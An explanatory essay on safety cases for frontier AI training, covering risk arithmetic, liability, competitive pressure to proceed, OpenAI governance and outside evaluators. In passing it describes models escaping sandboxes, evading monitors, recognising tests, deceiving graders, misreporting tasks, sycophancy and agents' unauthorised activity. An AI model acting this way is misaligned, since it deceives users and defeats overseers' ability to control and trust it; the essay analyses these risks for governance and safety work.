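A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why the risk from a system is acceptable for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries with dangerous machinery adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes the method as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

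A developer might argue that a particular training run will not harm anyone outside the company because the model is unlikely to try to escape its sandbox, the sandbox will probably hold if it does, and staff will probably stop the model before it does damage if the sandbox fails. The evidence might be tests of the model's behaviour, attempts by other agents to escape the sandbox, and drills that time the staff's response. A critic can then challenge a specific step in the argument instead of a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously.

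Suppose the developer estimates that the model will try to escape in one run in 100, that one attempt in 50 will succeed, and that staff will miss one escape in ten. Multiplying these gives one harmful escape in 50,000 runs, or about a 2% chance of at least one harmful escape over 1,000 runs. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at avoiding the monitors. If staff would miss half of the successful escapes, the chance rises to almost 10%. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities, ignore the risk because the product is tiny, and gain a false sense of control.

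OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in complex ways, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

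The guidelines cover technical safeguards, the way the company makes decisions, and the investigation of incidents. For example, developers should keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions and set thresholds that block a run if the model too often recognises that it is being tested. Before a run, staff should write down how it might go wrong, any dissent, and the risks that remain. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then have to approve the run.

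### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, wrote their paper before OpenAI published its guidelines. They argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not much of the method. Under most proposals for AI, developers would argue at the point of release that tests have found no dangerous behaviour. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system goes out of use. The safety of an aircraft engine, for example, depends on decisions made throughout its design as well as on successful test flights.

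The guidelines address part of this objection, since they apply during training and include questions about how the developer chose its tasks and graders. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not use by staff or release to the public, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing the argument by stage, because choices at one stage affect the risk at another. For instance, a model that learns to deceive its graders in training may deceive users after release.

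They also warn of "paper safety", in which a document serves only to approve a decision the organisation has already made. One critic, Greenblatt, thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Much depends on whether unwelcome evidence can change the decision, so OpenAI's written dissents would help only if a strong one could delay a training run.

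### Which failure rate is tolerable

A safety case has to argue that a system meets some chosen level of risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* treats "safe enough" as meaning that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide what is unacceptable. OpenAI has not published the failure rates that ruled out GPT-6.1 Astra or the rates it would have accepted. Jain compared the model with its predecessor, which is a reasonable way to notice a decline but a weak standard of safety. If a model misreports one task in 10,000 and customers give it 10 million tasks a day, it misreports 1,000 of them. A successor with the same rate and twice as much use would misreport 2,000 a day, even though it is no worse than the first model.

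Some people think no rate of harm to outsiders is tolerable. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, argues that a company should train this way only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure. If that is hard to guarantee, he says, that is the laboratory's problem. Taken literally, his standard might rule out this kind of training altogether, since no known method provides a guarantee. thezvi would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could pay for it and did, but not if the damage had no clear limit.

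In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, argues that developers should estimate the total risk to society and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. It also argues that a list of worrying scenarios will leave out outcomes that nobody could have expected. This is a serious problem for a safety case, which can address only the hazards its writers thought of, and equally for the estimate of total risk that MIRI wants.

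### Who bears the harm

A developer's estimate of costs and benefits may differ from society's even if its staff are honest and competent. Suppose a training run would bring the company a gain *G*, with probability *p* of an accident that does damage *H*, and the company would pay a share *s* of that damage. If the company considers only its own money, it goes ahead if *G* > *psH*. The run is worthwhile for society as a whole only if *G* + *B* > *pH*, where *B* is the benefit to other people.

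In an invented example, a company would gain $1 billion from a training run that has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and it would pay a tenth of any damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, of which the company's share is $200 million. The company therefore expects to profit by going ahead, but the run does more expected harm than good unless other people gain more than $1 billion from it. They might, if the model helps to develop medicines. Even then, the people who gain may not be the ones an accident would harm, and nobody asked Hugging Face whether it accepted the risk.

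Making the company pay more of *H* would bring the two calculations closer together. But a court has to know what happened, and Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their tests and safeguards for others to establish who is liable. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which makes claims easier to bring. Even when a claim succeeds, a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds the value of everything it owns.

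In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide rules. thezvi is unsure whether the claim has legal merit.

### Who may say stop

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety policy that defines the Critical level, sets out who in the company formally decides whether a risk is acceptable. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. On-call staff can pause a training run in an emergency, but the leaders who decide whether to restart it are also responsible for the company's progress.

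The independence of OpenAI's safety staff from its research side is disputed. In July, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that faster training and shorter release cycles had increased the demands on safety. Chen argued that the change would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions. It could also make it harder for them to overrule research, since the head of safety now reports to an executive responsible for both. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

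Employees also have to believe they can object without losing their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October. The company says that they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers say they acted within their duties and warn that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly. The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Either way, remaining staff may be more careful about what they tell outside evaluators.

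Accidents in other industries show what can happen when an organisation discounts its own warnings. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the space shuttle's rubber seals could fail in the cold. Kroll and colleagues describe how organisational and political conditions hid and undermined such concerns, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". Business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in the 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the subsystem worked differently in the new aircraft, pilots did not know about key differences, and fatal accidents followed.

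OpenAI had a milder failure of the same kind in 2025, when it released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o after expert testers said the model felt slightly off. It did act on the warning about GPT-6.1 Astra. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety roles, rewards for habitual critics, and a thorough review after every near miss. One good decision doesn't show that an organisation has these habits, because the pressure may be greater next time.

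### The cost of delaying alone

Some of that pressure comes from competitors. Suppose the $1 billion gain in the earlier example comes entirely from customers whom one laboratory would win from another that paused. If both pause or both proceed, no customers move. Each laboratory that proceeds still creates $2 billion of expected damage and pays $200 million of it. The table shows the first laboratory's result in billions of dollars.

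| | Rival pauses | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pauses | 0 | −1.0 |
| Laboratory proceeds | +0.8 | −0.2 |

The laboratory does better by proceeding whatever its rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. Both therefore proceed and end up worse off than if both had paused, while other people bear $3.6 billion of expected damage. Either an agreement that both could trust or full liability would change the outcome. If each laboratory had to pay the whole $2 billion, the payoff from proceeding would be −1.0 if its rival paused and −2.0 if it didn't, so pausing would be better either way.

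The argument has limits, since OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals. But the pauses lasted only days or weeks, and the company says its new security standards brought great cost and delays to its research. A year-long pause would probably lose it far more customers.

Several AI companies once promised to accept such costs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes early company policies that set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to do this in February 2026, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is consistent with the table, because a company with a large lead can pause without losing many customers. But the promise no longer applies when competition is closest,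 which is probably when the temptation to take risks is greatest.

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that Altman has criticised companies that say they will slow down or act responsibly only if others do. His objection is fair when a company uses its rivals as an excuse, but there is still a reason to coordinate, because a pause by one company protects the public only from that company's models.

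### The dispute over slowing down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded in each company, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman and Elon Musk signalled support. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment research, told Wired that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed.

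The Trump administration opposes a slowdown. President Trump, his ally David Sacks and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argue that the industry needs no new laws or regulations to make its technology safe (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also opposes a slowdown and has pointed out that Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

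Zuckerberg's example supports part of his case. If companies delay flawed models voluntarily, an industry-wide slowdown would also hold back models that are ready and delay their benefits. A slowdown limited to a few American companies could also help others catch up, since open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. But voluntary delays depend on each company's judgement of its own model and its willingness to bear the cost. The government has not always left that judgement to companies. In June it imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

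Competitors that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, which restricts agreements not to compete. thezvi suggested that Anthropic could respond to OpenAI's restraint by holding back its next large models, but advised it not to announce any commitment because of legal concerns. A company does not have this problem when a law or court requires it to delay.

### Outside checks and which of them bind

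On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether monitors would detect a model doing so. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how removals affect its conclusions, but it can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

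thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that the access falls short of what Altman promised in September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presents the scheme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. That accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

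| Arrangement | What it provides | Legally required? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded assessors | Outside experts with access to models, code and staff | No, though OpenAI has signed agreements with them |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | No |
| OpenAI's incident reports | Public accounts of misbehaviour by its models | No, under the framework OpenAI adopted in September |
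| California's frontier AI law | Published safety frameworks | Yes |
| Illinois's audits | An audit every year | Yes, from 2028 |

The requirements that OpenAI (2026) cites in its Frontier Governance Framework include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Illinois will go further by requiring annual audits, but these could easily miss a model that a company trains, tests and releases between audits. OpenAI went from the Hugging Face breach to a second pause in about ten weeks. Embedded assessors can follow a training run as it happens, but the company could decline to renew their agreements.

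An auditor also needs a standard to judge against. If that standard is the company's own policy, an audit can show whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether they were strict enough. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Common standards could stop a careful company from losing customers to a careless one, provided the careless one joins or the law requires it to comply. The companies know more than any legislature about what their models can do, so they have to help write the technical tests. But if they also set the acceptable failure rate, the people who would be harmed will again have no part in the decision.
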